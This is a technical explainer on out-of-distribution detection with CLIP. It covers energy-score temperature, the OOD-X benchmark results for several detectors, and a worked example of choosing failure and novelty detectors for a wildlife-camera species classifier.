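CLIP can act as a classifier without any training images. A developer writes a caption for each known class, such as "a photo of a dalmatian". CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the image's vector and each caption's vector, then predicts the class with the highest similarity. MCM, a basic detection score for CLIP, is based on the image's best match among the known class names.

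The energy formula also works on these similarities, but the temperature needs care. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so at T = 1 their exponentials differ little and the score is close to log K plus the average similarity. Suppose there are 1,000 classes. One image has a similarity of 0.30 to "dalmatian" and 0.15 to every other name, while another has 0.16 to all of them:

| Image | Energy score, T = 1 | Energy score, T = 0.01 |
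|---|---|---|
| One clear match | 7.058 | 0.300 |
| No clear match | 7.068 | 0.229 |

At T = 1, an image that matches nothing in particular scores as more familiar than one with a clear match. Lowering the temperature to 0.01, about the value CLIP uses, corrects the ranking. The usual advice for energy on ordinary logits is the opposite, since T = 1 works well there.

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, computed energy from CLIP's image-text similarities and found that scores for known classes in a changed style still overlapped heavily with scores for OOD images. They therefore learn a second set of captions for unknown content and subtract its energy score from the known classes' score. Anything that raises an image's similarity to every caption by the same amount then cancels out. They report large gains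 in near-OOD detection on two full-spectrum benchmarks.

Success on the usual test sets says little about harder ones. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, built three benchmarks, known together as OOD-X:

- ImageNet-X divides ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 500 known and 500 new ones and splits closely related classes between the two. Dalmatians are known, for example, and Great Pyrenees dogs are new.
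- ImageNet-FS-X adds renditions, corrupted photographs and newly collected photographs to both halves, so a change of style no longer gives the new classes away.
- Wilds-FS-X uses wildlife photographs from automatic cameras (iWildCam) and satellite images of buildings and land use (FMoW), with new camera locations or later years as the change in appearance.

They tested nine CLIP-based detectors. The table gives AUROC in per cent for MCM and the four methods that came first in at least one column:

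| Method | Usual far-OOD sets | SSB-hard and NINCO | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.52 | 63.72 | 74.32 | 68.83 | 76.42 | 52.80 |
| NegLabel | 94.83 | 70.44 | 72.15 | 68.50 | 78.74 | 53.73 |
| CLIPN-A | 93.76 | 82.51 | 77.08 | 69.81 | 61.60 | 55.89 |
| NegPrompt | 92.73 | 76.91 | 80.95 | 75.14 | 57.62 | 56.33 |
| CoOp | 92.38 | 67.54 | 76.63 | 69.41 | 71.35 | 56.44 |

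NegLabel, CLIPN-A and NegPrompt add labels or prompts for unknown content, while CoOp learns better wording for the known classes from 16 images of each. NegPrompt was the best of the nine methods on ImageNet-X and the worst on iWildCam. Every method performed close to chance on satellite images.

CLIP may be a poor classifier in a specialised field. Without training images, it correctly labelled only 7.6% of the iWildCam photographs from familiar locations, although MCM separated known from new species with an AUROC of 76.4%. Training with CoOp on 16 images per class raised accuracy to 40.8%, but CoOp's detection result was worse than MCM's. A developer could keep an ordinary classifier to label images and use CLIP only to detect new classes. Noda and colleagues did not compare CLIP with ordinary classifiers, so their results don't show whether this would beat the energy score.

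### A worked selection: wildlife cameras

Suppose a conservation agency runs a fine-tuned vision transformer that recognises 90 animal species. The agency's cameras take 10,000 photographs a week, and staff can check 500 of them. The agency wants correct counts of the 90 species and early notice of any others.

**The first step is to measure accuracy.** Staff label a random sample from the newest camera sites and find that the classifier misclassifies 25% of the known animals. Even a perfect failure detector would flag about 2,500 photographs a week, five times as many as staff can check. The agency should improve the classifier before choosing a detector, for example by adding images from the new sites to its training data. Li and colleagues likewise argue that many applications need models that handle noisy images or images from another hospital, instead of just flagging them. Suppose retraining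 cuts the error rate to 4%, or about 400 photographs a week.

To build a test from the same cameras, the agency trains a copy of the classifier without ten of the species and uses their photographs as examples of new classes. It uses five of these species to choose the score and the other five to check that choice. The photographs share cameras, backgrounds and lighting with those of the known species, so a detector can't succeed by recognising a different source.

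MSP is the candidate score for detecting classification errors. For new species, the agency compares MSP, max-logit, energy, Maha++, ViM and the residual score, which did well on fine-tuned transformers. It sets each score's threshold to reject 1% of correctly classified photographs from the new sites. Suppose that, out of 200 photographs of the first five species, MSP catches 50, max-logit 58 and ViM 100, with the other scores in between. Max-logit's eight extra catches could all come from one species, so they would not justify choosing it over MSP. ViM's lead would be large enough to take seriously if it held for most of the five species and again for the other five.

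The system should use two thresholds, one for MSP and one for ViM, and send a photograph to staff if either method rejects it. Together they reject at most 2% of correctly classified photographs, or about 190 a week. If MSP catches half of the 400 errors and ViM catches half of the 50 photographs of unlisted species, staff receive about 415 photographs a week, which is within their limit.

**Some photographs should go to a person whatever their score.** If the label "leopard" triggers a costly ranger patrol, staff should check every photograph with that label. The detector misses about 25 photographs a week of unlisted species, which may be tolerable for population counts but not for spotting an invasive species early. If the agency can name the species it fears, it should collect photographs of that species and train the classifier to recognise it. If it can't, people have to look at every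 photograph from the sites where a new species is most likely to arrive.

Staff could also check what the detector accepts by labeling 50 randomly chosen accepted photographs a week. After ten weeks, the 500 photographs should contain about ten classifier errors, enough to notice if accuracy has fallen sharply. They would contain only one or two animals from unlisted species, too few to estimate how many the detector misses.
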